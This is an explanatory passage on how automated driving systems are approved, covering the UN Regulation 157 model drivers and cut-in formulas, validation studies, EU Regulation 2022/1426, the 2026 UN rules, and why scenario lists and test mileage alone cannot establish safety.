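Here u is the model driver's speed and w the other car's, in metres per second, and 0.75 is the reaction time in seconds. The first formula assumes that the model driver brakes comfortably, at 4 m/s², and the second that it brakes as hard as it can, at 6 m/s². Both allow for the other car making an emergency stop at 7 m/s².

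At 100 km/h, behind a car travelling at 70 km/h, the safe distance is 92 metres and the unsafe distance is 58 metres. The model adds a 2-metre margin to each, so it begins to brake gently when the gap falls below 94 metres, brakes at about 2 m/s² at 77 metres, and reaches 4 m/s² at 60 metres. A second measure for emergencies, based on the speed difference alone, takes effect below 15 metres and raises the braking to the full 6 m/s² at 12 metres. Each reaction begins only after the 0.75-second delay.

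The first model driver would not brake in this situation until the gap was under 17 metres, where the TTC drops below 2 seconds. The second can respond more than 70 metres earlier, and a slight sideways drift is enough to trigger it. At a gap of 77 metres, two 4.5-metre cars need about 10 seconds to pass each other. If their sides are 1.7 metres apart, the path check detects a conflict when the other car drifts sideways at just 16 centimetres per second.

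### Track tests and road tests

Annex 5 lists eight groups of track tests. They cover lane keeping, stationary obstacles, following another vehicle, cut-ins, obstacles that appear when the car ahead swerves, sensor range, lane changes, and harmless objects such as a manhole cover, for which the car should not brake hard. The list is a minimum, and the authority may add tests anywhere in the system's ODD.

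The manufacturer knows the test groups in advance but does not choose the values. For cut-ins, the authority must vary the gap, the closing speed and the sideways speed, and must use cars that speed up or slow down as well as cars at constant speed. It also uses motorcycle dummies if suitable ones exist. The pass criteria come from the general requirements rather than a table of expected results, and they apply to every combination of values within the range for which the manufacturer designed the system. For example, in a constant-speed cut-in with a closing speed of 30 km/h and a gap of 9 metres, the TTC is 1.08 seconds and the car must avoid a crash. With a gap of 8 metres, the TTC is 0.96 seconds and the formula no longer requires the car to avoid one.

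The authority must include difficult cases and, where they exist, cases in which a collision is unavoidable. It decides how to classify difficulty, but the annex offers a method for each model driver. Under the first method, a cut-in is difficult if braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent the crash, and unavoidable if even 7.6 m/s² would not. Under the second, the two fuzzy values determine the class. The first method classes no decelerations as difficult, so an authority that relies on it will take its difficult tests from cut-ins and cut-outs.

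The regulation covers crashes that nobody could avoid, because a system might detect that it cannot prevent a collision and stop trying to make it less severe. The manufacturer has to show, through documents or a test, that the system does not change its strategy unreasonably in such a case.

Road tests follow the track tests. The authority picks the route and the time of day, and the annex calls for at least five hours in heavy congestion and, if the ODD includes it, ten hours in free-flowing traffic. Some events are mandatory, such as a car merging from a slip road. Others, such as roadworks or an approaching ambulance, are only recommended, and if they don't occur the manufacturer can submit documents instead. At the earlier illustration's rate of two cut-ins an hour, 15 hours of driving would include about 30. If one cut-in in 100 is severe, the chance of meeting a severe one is about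 one in four. The road tests can reveal clumsy everyday driving, but the evidence on dangerous cut-ins has to come from the track and from the audit of the manufacturer's safety documents. Simulation can support the audit but cannot replace the physical tests.

Because the authority chooses the values, developers have good reason to satisfy the formula across the whole range, and a car that does so handles cut-ins better. But developers can still predict much of the test. The difficulty methods are public and the software for the second model driver is freely available, so a developer can map the difficult region before the authority does. The targets are predictable too. The authority may use an ordinary production car or a soft dummy built to an ISO standard. It may also use robot vehicles that imitate road users with weak radar reflections, such as very small cars or cars with plastic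 bodywork. Only these optional robot vehicles would expose a system that recognises the standard targets better than real traffic.

The list does not cover every situation an ALKS may meet. Authorities can ask for evidence on extra cases, such as wrong-way drivers or faded lane markings. The EU regulation and the new UN rules of 2026 deal with unlisted situations in more detail.

### How the model drivers compare with real ones

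An authority that uses a model driver assumes that the model performs like a competent and careful person. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested that assumption on real near-crashes. They found only one earlier evaluation, in which Mattas and colleagues applied both models to everyday motorway traffic filmed by drones. Everyday traffic can show whether a model brakes too readily, but it provides little evidence of whether the model would avoid a crash.

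The near-crashes came from SHRP2, an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. The researchers started from 685 cut-in events and reviewed the first 209 with usable data. They excluded events with slow traffic, sharp bends, distracted drivers or poor video, and those in which the driver swerved rather than braked, which left 38. For each of these, they reconstructed the other car's path from the video, frame by frame. They then removed the human driver's braking and kept the car at constant speed until the model being tested triggered braking, at which point the model took control. The other car kept to its recorded path.

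| | Human drivers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a braking response | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Typical start of braking | – | 0.5 s later than the human | 0.7 s earlier than the human |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first model braked later than the human in 27 of its 34 responses. Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash, and the model still crashed in 3 of those 24. All three crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly. As the worked example above shows, the model's delays are fixed, so a car that crosses the lane faster is further into the path before braking starts. Real drivers probably react to the speed of the movement as well as to the position.

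The second model braked earlier than the human in 28 of 38 events, and by more than 2 seconds in five of them. In one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Mattas and colleagues had already found that the model often reacted to cars that never left their lane.

The human drivers had no crashes partly because the 38 events were selected as near-crashes. But only three of the original 685 events were crashes, so the selection can't have improved their record much. The first model's exact failure rate is far less certain, since three failures in 24 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 32 per cent. The finding that it brakes late is more reliable because it is based on all 34 responses.

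Olleja and colleagues believe that the drivers in their sample were average or somewhat worse, because two-thirds were under 35 and SHRP2 found most of its near-crashes by looking for harsh manoeuvres, which a driver who slows down early doesn't need. If they are right, a competent and careful driver should have braked earlier than these people did, and the first model falls even further short of its description.

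The two errors have opposite effects on approval. If the model driver is too slow, it crashes where a good driver would not. Those collisions count as unpreventable, so the ALKS is allowed to have them too. If the model driver is too cautious, the standard can become stricter than any human could meet. Suppose a car drifts slightly towards the lane marking, and two seconds later its driver suddenly pulls across. The second model has already slowed down for the drift and avoids the crash, so the collision counts as preventable, although a careful person might have seen nothing unusual until too late. The stricter error is safer, but it could reward cars that brake for every slight drift in the next lane.

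### How simplified scenarios change the result

Whether a model driver crashes can also depend on how engineers simplify real traffic into a scenario. Annex 3 describes a cut-in mainly by the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and the sideways speed of the car cutting in. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) examined what such simplification leaves out.

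Researchers picked out 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 decelerations from drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. None of the recordings contained a crash or near-crash, so the researchers created dangerous situations by running each event ten times, shortening the headway from 2 seconds to 0.2. Headway is the time a car needs to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead. They then simulated every event twice, once with the recorded movements and once with a simplified version, and compared the results.

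Four model drivers took part. Two were the drivers of Annex 3. A third turned the cut-in formula of paragraph 5.2.5.2 into a driver that brakes at the last permissible moment. The fourth followed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of distance rules, and braked when the other car was too close both lengthways and sideways. With the recorded movements, they crashed this often:

| Model driver | Cut-in (3,620 runs) | Cut-out (8,190 runs) | Deceleration (4,820 runs) |
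|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in formula | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| First Annex 3 model | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| Second Annex 3 model | 387 | 23 | 15 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 266 | 21 | 6 |

These are not crash rates for real traffic, since hardly anyone follows at 0.2 seconds, and an ALKS at 60 km/h has to keep at least 1.6 seconds. They still show a large difference between the models. In the deceleration runs, the first Annex 3 model crashed in 27 per cent of cases and the second in 0.3 per cent. An authority could use either model as guidance and, depending on which it chose, reach opposite conclusions about hundreds of events. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers implemented the first model. Their version reacts only when the TTC is low, however hard the car ahead is braking, whereas the model in Annex 3 reacts once that car brakes at more than 5 m/s².

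To measure the effect of simplification, the researchers counted how many failures with the recorded movements reappeared in the simplified version (recall), and how many failures in the simplified version were also failures with the recorded movements (precision). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

If 100 recorded events end in a crash, and the simplified versions produce 80 crashes, 60 of which match the recorded ones, recall is 0.6, precision is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. A failure could mean a crash, a time to collision of less than 1 second, or a situation that needed nearly all the available braking.

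For cut-ins, the version closest to the regulation assumes that the other car keeps a constant speed. Also including that car's average acceleration or braking brought the results closer to those of the recordings. Treating the lane change as instantaneous mostly made the results worse, because the model driver had less time to react and failed in situations that it had handled in the recordings. The best results generally came from using four or five values that a statistical method extracted from the recorded movements. For decelerations, the regulation's version did poorly for most combinations of driver and failure criterion, mainly because it missed failures that occurred with the recorded movements.

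A missed failure can make an approval test too strict or too lenient. If the model driver crashes in the real event but not in the simplified one, the authority will class the collision as preventable and expect too much of the ALKS. If the simplification instead hides a crash by the ALKS, the system passes the test although it would have crashed in the real event. Developers who tune a system on simplified scenarios may never see the second error, because every run in their simulator uses the same simplification.

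De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that future amendments require whoever simplifies a scenario to justify the choice for the system, scenario and measure of failure in question. They do not recommend adding as much detail as possible, because every extra value makes it harder to estimate from limited data how often each combination of values occurs, and leaves more combinations to test. They suggest running some recorded events unsimplified alongside the simplified scenarios, which would also show when the simplification no longer fits.

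## What European and UN rules require for situations not on the list

UN Regulation 157 covers one kind of road and requires a human to be available to take over. The European Union's regulation for fully automated vehicles, (EU) 2022/1426, has neither restriction. It applies to vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel between fixed hubs, and cars that park themselves. These vehicles may encounter anything from market stalls to motorway toll booths, and no list could include every situation.

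The European Commission addressed situations not on the list in Annex III of the regulation. Part 1 contains the listed scenarios and a duty to generate more. Part 2 covers the audit of the manufacturer's safety argument and processes, and Part 3 covers the authority's tests. Two further parts cover simulation and reporting after sale.

### The manufacturer's duty to add scenarios

The short list in Part 1 covers lane changes, turning and crossing, emergency manoeuvres, motorway entries and exits, and toll stations. Some entries set numerical requirements. When driving at up to 60 km/h in towns and on rural roads, the ADS must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, and a cyclist who does so at up to 15 km/h. If a parked van hides the pedestrian, the ADS must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. A manufacturer may depart from the listed numbers if it documents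 its own assumptions, supports them with in-service data, and shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk. However, it is unlikely to have in-service data before the first vehicles are on the road.

The manufacturer must then generate scenarios beyond those on the list to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" within the ODD. These include failures and traffic hazards. If the vehicle depends on a remote operator, they also include a lost connection or an operator who doesn't answer.

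An appendix sets out the method. Engineers list every kind of object in the ODD, what each might do, and how the vehicle should respond. The appendix's examples range from a braking lead vehicle to animals, debris and shopping trolleys that roll into the lane. For a shuttle that passes a weekly street market, an engineer might add a parasol that the wind blows across the road. In the nominal version, the parasol lands 40 metres ahead. In a critical version, it lands 10 metres ahead and hides the stallholder chasing it. In a failure version, one of the shuttle's sensors cuts out as the parasol lands.

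Engineers then need values for these scenarios, and according to the appendix, critical values "shouldn't be limited to values already observed in documented data bases". For example, a haulier might have recorded thousands of motorway cut-ins, none with a closing speed above 45 km/h. If a car pulls off the hard shoulder at 20 km/h in front of a lorry travelling at 80 km/h, the closing speed is 60 km/h. An engineer can work this out from the road layout without a recording. But the appendix's wording is only a recommendation, with "should" where the duties around it have "shall", and it gives no rule for how far beyond the data to go.

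### The audit and the fatality target

Under Part 2, the manufacturer must explain to the authority how the system works and why it is safe. Its analysis must work from possible hazards down to the design and from the design up to possible hazards. It must cover situations in which the system misinterprets its surroundings, foreseeable misuse, and how the manufacturer chose its scenarios. The most sensitive material stays on the manufacturer's premises, where the authority can inspect it. In its spot checks, the authority also considers whether the test plans are robust enough, for example whether they include a reasonable share of the chosen scenarios.

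The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority must withdraw it after finding major failings that the manufacturer doesn't fix immediately. This requirement matters for unlisted situations because the manufacturer must have processes to find safety gaps after vehicles are sold and to update those vehicles.

The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. The manufacturer has to meet this standard both for the system as a whole and in each safety-relevant scenario, so a shuttle's excellent results in merging can't offset poor results with cyclists. However, a situation that nobody has identified has no criterion of its own and can count only towards the overall risk.

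The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria for the total risk. A footnote gives an indicative figure for market introduction of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, accumulates about 5.5 million hours a year. At that rate, it would average one fatality about every 22 months.

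Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, a voluntary guide from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, stress that the figure is only an example. A manufacturer may choose injuries, collisions or another measure, and should compare its vehicle with similar services, such as a robotaxi with taxis or a shuttle with buses. The guide gives reasons to set a stricter target than the footnote's: accident statistics mix careful drivers with careless ones, and the public may be less willing to accept crashes by automated vehicles.

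The target is the closest thing in the regulation to a numerical limit on harm from unlisted situations. For example, suppose a vehicle meets an unlisted situation once in 10,000 hours and kills someone in one of every 1,000 such encounters. The resulting risk is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so this situation alone reaches the target. Ciuffo and colleagues describe how a manufacturer could combine the residual risks of many scenarios into one figure to compare with the target, although they warn against simply adding them up. But the manufacturer needs a frequency and a severity for each scenario, and it has neither for a situation nobody has thought of. Proving the total from road driving alone would require an enormous number of hours.

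### The authority's own tests

In Part 3, as under UN Regulation 157, the authority chooses the test values and the pass criteria apply to every safety-relevant combination. The obstacles are more varied because these vehicles also drive in towns. They include a dustbin, a fallen bicycle or traffic sign, and a rolling ball.

Part 3 lets the authority request scenarios beyond those listed, as long as they are part of the ODD. For conditions that are not tested but may occur within the ODD, the manufacturer must show to the authority's satisfaction that the vehicle remains safely under control. This formally puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but an authority that never thinks to ask about a parasol is unlikely to notice that the evidence on parasols is missing.

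The text leaves much to the discretion of individual authorities, and an approval from any one of them gives access to the whole EU market. The Joint Research Centre (2025) has since added guidance on the authority's own tests and on the operational design domain (ODD), to help harmonise practice across the EU.

### Automated valet parking since March 2026

Since 2022, EU rules had limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. Regulation (EU) 2026/481, which took effect on 24 March 2026, added the technical requirements that the European Commission considered necessary before lifting that limit for automated valet parking. In automated valet parking, a car drives itself from a drop-off point to a parking space and back, at no more than 30 km/h.

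The new Annex V removes the limits on the duty to avoid collisions. The system must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its direction of driving, whether they cut in, cross or are already in the way. The cut-in formula, which sets a threshold for collisions the vehicle need not avoid, doesn't apply.

The duty to avoid every collision covers unlisted situations, and it works because the speeds are low. On a motorway, the same duty would prevent automated vehicles from operating. With the regulation's usual braking assumptions (6 m/s² after an effective delay of 0.25 seconds), a car at 30 km/h stops in just under 8 metres. If a child can step out from behind a pillar 3 metres ahead, the car could drive at no more than about 17 km/h to stop in time. The manufacturer has to set the top speed to suit the car park, so in practice the duty acts as a speed limit.

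The tests use what the annex calls the smallest relevant object, meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers place it around the parked car, behind curves, and at the top and bottom of ramps. The manufacturer specifies this object, so if it chooses a standing child one metre tall, the basic tests include no crawling toddler, although the duty to avoid every collision still covers toddlers. An authority that notices the gap can demand another test. At the authority's request, additional scenarios "can be executed" under the 2022 text and "shall be executed" under Annex V.

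### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two rules for automated driving with matching technical provisions, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation 185. The session report in UNECE's *ADS: Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026) records the vote on the Global Technical Regulation on 24 June. Twelve parties voted for it: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

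The summary in UNECE's *ADS: Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, in addition to the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring. Sidley adds that the draft requires regular independent audits, internal and external. The system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.

Under these rules, the manufacturer's argument about a situation matters more than whether the situation is on an official list. In a safety case, a manufacturer might claim that the vehicle stops for any solid object more than 30 centimetres high, and support this with tests on boxes, animals and fallen bicycles. If the claim is sound, it also covers an untested object such as a parasol. An assessor has to judge whether the evidence supports such a broad claim, which is harder than checking whether a car stopped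 in time.

The rules still include some lists. An annex to Regulation 185 describes animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, according to session reports that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces.

No country applies Regulation 185 yet, although UN News reported in June that the new rules would enter into force in about a month. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of the parties object during the six-month period that the United Nations opened on 30 July. Otherwise it enters into force on adoption, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and any country can still opt out.

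| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | In force since September 2022; valet parking rules added in March 2026 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Draft, open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Established on 24 June 2026; countries have to write it into their own law |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published on 30 July 2026; applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028 |

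China has its own detailed, mandatory standard alongside the UN approach. In January 2026 its representative told the UN working party that the national rules built on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions, according to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until July 2027.

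The drafters have already begun a second phase of work, and some of its papers, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, concern weak points in the new approach. The United Kingdom found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. The reasons for such a model's behaviour are hard to understand, so an assessor has less evidence for judging how it would behave in an untested situation.

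### Can an assessor ask for a missing scenario?

If an assessor reads a safety case and notices that nobody tested the vehicle with, say, a horse and rider, the EU regulation allows the authority to request that scenario if it belongs to the ODD. Under the UN rules, what the assessor can do depends on the review of the manufacturer's own tests and the confirmatory tests the assessor then carries out. In April 2026 the drafters received competing proposals on how to explain both.

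Two of them came from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE's *ADS: Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026) would let the assessor identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request more tests "under agreed upon protocols". The assessor could also vary the starting conditions or parameter ranges, and examine how the vehicle behaves as it leaves its operational design domain (ODD). The variations would have to be reasonable and feasible with the manufacturer's test tools. The results would have to be comparable with the manufacturer's earlier results or with the system's expected behaviour.

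The other proposal, SAE's *ADS: Confirmatory testing/approval of manufacturer's scenarios* (2026), would change the stated purpose of the confirmatory tests from establishing whether the manufacturer's testing is "trustworthy" to establishing whether it is "accurate", which is narrower. If the assessor repeats ten of the manufacturer's tests and gets the same results, the testing was accurate, even if it left out every difficult case. SAE would leave the search for omissions to the earlier review.

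A third proposal, the European Commission's *ADS: Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), starts from the claims in the safety case. When choosing confirmatory tests, the assessor may consider the system description, the safety concept and those claims, and may test inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. If the safety case claims that the vehicle stops for all large animals, the assessor could test that with a horse. Virtual tests would have to stay within the scope of the simulation tools, so a simulator without a model of a horse couldn't run that test.

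All the proposals give the assessor some influence over the scenarios, but they differ in how much warning the developer gets. Under SAE's procedure, the assessor tells the manufacturer which scenario is missing, the two agree on a protocol, and the manufacturer supplies the evidence. The manufacturer can therefore tune the system to that scenario before supplying the evidence. A scenario that the assessor chooses alone and runs without notice could serve as a held-out test.

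A further proposal, the European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation: Proposal to explain para. 8.3.2.1.2.* (2026), lists four things to check together to notice whether something is missing: the operating environment, the vehicle's driving skills, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. According to a footnote, none of the four is enough on its own to document coverage robustly.

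The guidance document that should settle these questions is not final. Drafters dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes in July 2026. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the working party sent a revised version to the UN forum for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027. Even if adopted, the guidance will have limited force because, according to UNECE's *ADS: Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026), it explains the rules without introducing new obligations. A manufacturer that refuses an assessor's request could therefore argue that only the regulation is binding.

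### The French argument against finite lists

*Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from the French transport ministry's DGITM, argues that responding safely to a regulator's finite list of scenarios must not count as a demonstration of safety. If it did, the regulator would become responsible for choosing the right scenarios. European law gives that responsibility to the manufacturer, who must consider everything reasonably foreseeable.

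DGITM would still keep lists, but would use them to look for gaps in what the manufacturer has considered. If a scenario on the regulator's list lies within the vehicle's ODD and the manufacturer never considered it, the regulator has good reason to suspect that the manufacturer missed other foreseeable situations too. A gap therefore counts against the manufacturer, but passing every listed scenario doesn't prove that the vehicle is safe.

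DGITM divides the work as follows:

- The manufacturer defines the ODD and decides which scenarios to consider in the design.
- The regulator lists families of scenarios that represent the most common situations in the most common ODDs. The list stays general, with functional or logical scenarios and no exact values.
- The manufacturer justifies leaving out any family that lies outside its ODD. For the rest, it identifies the most severe cases, which DGITM calls the severity envelope.
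- Testers then choose concrete scenarios within the envelope, possibly at random.

This arrangement makes the list harder to overfit to, since nobody publishes the exact values. It also makes the manufacturer commit to limits in advance. If the envelope for cut-ins ends at a closing speed of 60 km/h and a vehicle later crashes at 65, the manufacturer has to explain why it set the limit at 60.

The envelope's weak point is the assumption that a system which copes with the most severe cases in a family also copes with the milder ones. Like the assumption that a vehicle behaves similarly between tested values, this is reasonable for braking but less so for perception. Suppose radar software filters out almost stationary objects to avoid false alarms. The vehicle might brake correctly for a fast-moving car but fail to detect one crawling out of a driveway at 2 km/h. If severity is measured by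 speed, this failure is well inside the envelope, where the manufacturer has no reason to look. Enough random tests inside the envelope could find it.

DGITM also reports a small exercise that supports its doubts about lists. In one day of discussion at a seminar in September 2024, officials and technical organisations proposed functional scenarios, including some missing from the existing lists in regulations and research projects. The exercise doesn't show how often the added scenarios occur in traffic.

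To find scenarios that existing lists overlook, DGITM suggests starting from several sources, including driving exams, accident data, courtesy towards other road users, and secondary crashes, in which the response to one road user endangers another. It also sees promise in the vaguest rules of the highway code. Unlike a rule about stop signs, a rule such as "do not be surprised and do not surprise others" applies to a parasol as well as to a cut-in. However, a rule this vague is difficult to turn into a test that two laboratories would score in the same way.

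### Who decides what is reasonably foreseeable?

Most of these duties depend on the phrase "reasonably foreseeable", which the EU regulation doesn't define. At least two readings are possible, and they require very different amounts of work.

Foreseeability can be read as a matter of frequency, as in TNO's StreetWise method, where events rarer than a chosen rate don't count as foreseeable. Ciuffo and colleagues read "foreseeable" more broadly, as roughly "conceivable". They recommend that manufacturers include every scenario they generate in the quantified risk analysis, even those they later label implausible.

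For example, suppose a vehicle comes across a mattress on the motorway once in 100,000 hours. A fleet that drives 5.5 million hours a year would meet about 55 mattresses a year. If the limit is one event per thousand hours, the mattress is not foreseeable and the manufacturer can ignore it. On the broader reading it is foreseeable, since anyone can imagine a badly tied load. The regulation's wording favours the broader reading. Its definition of critical scenarios includes unexpected conditions "with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", so rarity alone can't put a situation outside the duty.

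Ciuffo and colleagues say that, on the broad reading, a manufacturer has to consider every foreseeable situation but can use its risk analysis to decide which ones not to test. Their example of an extremely unlikely event is a driver who cuts in suddenly and then brakes fully on a clear, fast road. A manufacturer could record this case, estimate that it hardly ever happens, and run no test. Its duty is then mainly to record what it considered and why.

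In practice, the manufacturer makes the first decision. It defines the ODD, chooses how to generate scenarios, collects the evidence and sets the acceptance criteria. The evidence can include its own test drives, accident records and studies of realistic driving. The authority can reject the result, but it relies largely on the manufacturer's documents and checks only samples of them. Manufacturers have an incentive to read the phrase narrowly because doing so saves money on tests, and an authority with few specialists may find it difficult to challenge them. DGITM's list of scenario families would at least give such an authority an independent reference to check the documents against.

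Ciuffo and colleagues also treat the range of foreseeable situations as widening when an accident or a recording reveals one outside the existing descriptions. For example, a manufacturer may not foresee a mattress on the road the first time, but should consider that situation once it has been reported. Monitoring approved vehicles therefore has a legal as well as a technical purpose, since each report can extend what the manufacturer has to consider.

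Some limit is still necessary. In a UN discussion in May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. Some other experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects.

### What protects people when nobody foresaw the situation

No scenario can prepare a vehicle for an unforeseeable situation, so the EU regulation relies on general abilities instead. The vehicle must detect the risk of collision with other road users or a suddenly appearing obstacle, and brake or steer to avoid it. Software that brakes for anything solid in its path doesn't need to recognise a parasol to brake for it. But in one of the tests, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for an object it could safely drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. It therefore has to tell harmless objects from dangerous ones, including objects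 it has never seen.

The main fallback is the minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle slows down and stops in the safest possible place. It normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s², to avoid surprising the traffic behind. The vehicle must perform the manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary of its ODD or when a failure prevents it from driving, and it must aim to do so after an accident. Passengers must also be able to request it. The vehicle may set off again only after its own checks or a human operator confirms that the cause is gone.

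This fallback protects people only if something triggers it. The vehicle must recognise conditions such as rain, fog, darkness, the type of road and missing lane markings. A loose horse on a clear afternoon changes none of these conditions and involves no component failure. If the software classifies the horse as a harmless shadow, nothing triggers a stop. The fallback works best in situations that the system recognises as beyond its abilities, and much less well in those it confidently misclassifies. Stopping can also create a new danger, for instance on a level crossing or in front of an ambulance. The tests therefore also check that the vehicle doesn't block the lane with too many such stops.

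The manufacturer can also narrow the ODD. A shuttle that runs only on a fenced campus at 20 km/h will meet few horses and can stop quickly for any that appear. But an ODD can exclude only conditions that the manufacturer can describe and the vehicle can detect. It can exclude snow, which sensors and weather services can identify, but not "unusual situations" in general.

The law accepts the residual risk as long as the total risk is no higher than for human drivers, who also run into situations that nobody foresaw. Approving an automated vehicle means judging that it will do so no more often than human drivers, and with no greater harm. At the time of approval, there is no direct evidence of how it will handle unforeseen situations or how often it will meet them.

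### The case for a fixed list

One reason to keep a fixed list despite its gaps is that a second laboratory can repeat a fixed test and get the same result. If a car fails to stop for a bicycle at 15 km/h, the manufacturer can reproduce the failure, repair the fault and show that the repair worked. Even where the authority varies the test values, the EU regulation requires it to record them so that others can repeat the test.

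Equal treatment is a stronger argument for a fixed list. Suppose a vehicle would fail 5 per cent of the concrete scenarios in a family. If an authority draws ten at random, the vehicle has about a 60 per cent chance of passing them all, so two manufacturers with identical vehicles could easily get opposite results. With 60 random tests, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. Luck then matters much less, but 60 track tests take far longer than ten. A fixed list gives both manufacturers the same result, although it may be the wrong one.

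Differences between authorities create a similar problem. Under the EU system and the UN agreement behind Regulation 185, countries recognise each other's approvals. If one authority demands evidence on how a vehicle handles horses and parasols and another doesn't, manufacturers have a reason to apply to the second. A common minimum limits how far this can lower the standard.

Testing scenarios that aren't on the list can also reduce legal certainty. A manufacturer spends years on a vehicle before applying for approval. If an assessor can refuse the vehicle over a scenario nobody mentioned before, the manufacturer can't plan and may suspect the assessor of being arbitrary. SAE's conditions that requests be reasonable and follow an agreed protocol therefore make sense, even though they make the tests easier to anticipate. Clear requirements also protect the authority, because it can defend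 a refusal more easily when the vehicle missed a published threshold than when the manufacturer's argument failed to persuade an official.

Ciuffo and colleagues associate fixed pass/fail tests with simple scenarios, such as emergency braking for a pedestrian, where the expected response can be described without ambiguity. They propose a separate assessment for scenarios that are common, critical and easy to characterise but have no clear-cut correct response. A crowded street market may be one of these, because there are many acceptable ways to drive through it. To assess how a vehicle handles the market, an authority has to rely on the safety case and on tests whose details the developer can't predict.

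## How much of real driving a catalogue can cover

Any automated vehicle on public roads will eventually meet a situation that its catalogue does not contain. How often depends on coverage, which is the share of situations in the operational design domain (ODD) that the catalogue represents, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

A catalogue can fall short in three ways. It may lack a type of scenario, such as a wrong-way driver. It may include a type but too few cases of it, for instance cut-ins only at closing speeds up to 45 km/h. Or its descriptions may leave out a feature that matters, such as low sun behind the car that cuts in. More driving will eventually turn up a missing type, and more simulation can fill in missing cases, but neither helps with a feature that nobody records.

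### Why mileage alone cannot settle safety

An authority could try to avoid the problem by ignoring scenarios and simply counting deaths. If fatalities occur independently at a constant rate A, the chance of driving t hours without one is e^(−At). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below A, a tester needs t to be so large that a vehicle at that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

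t = −ln(0.05)/A ≈ 3/A

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Under this rule, showing that a system meets the EU's indicative target of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour takes 30 million hours of driving without a fatality. The fleet of 1,500 vehicles from the earlier example would need five and a half years to drive that long, and it would be carrying passengers throughout that time without the evidence that it meets the target.

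The test can also fail a safe vehicle, since even one ten times as safe as the target has a one-in-four chance of a fatality within 30 million hours. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) that the tester can't simply drive further after a fatality, because that would give a bad vehicle a second chance to pass by luck. A plan that allows one fatality from the start needs 47 million hours. A lower confidence level shortens the test. The standard ISO 21448 sets no minimum level, and one of its examples uses only 67 per cent, which would cut the 30 million hours to 11 million.

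The argument that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries from automated vehicles goes back to *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research organisation RAND. It started from a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an automated vehicle does no worse takes 275 million miles without a death (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). Estimating its death rate to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for a fleet of 100 cars (GlobalSpec).

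The smaller figure no longer looks impossible. The robotaxi company Waymo reported 271 million driverless miles in September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). But RAND's calculation assumes a constant fatality rate and no deaths, while Waymo has changed its software and moved into new cities over those miles. At an average of 15 mph, the distance also amounts to only about 18 million hours, well short of 30 million.

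Mileage is far more informative about common crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by an American insurers' research institute, found 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent, close to the 82 per cent that Waymo claims for its longer record, as reported in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). With 64 events, chance alone makes Waymo's crash rate uncertain by about a quarter either way, which is small compared with a 68 per cent difference. But this evidence comes from vehicles already in service, so an authority can't have it when it first approves a system.

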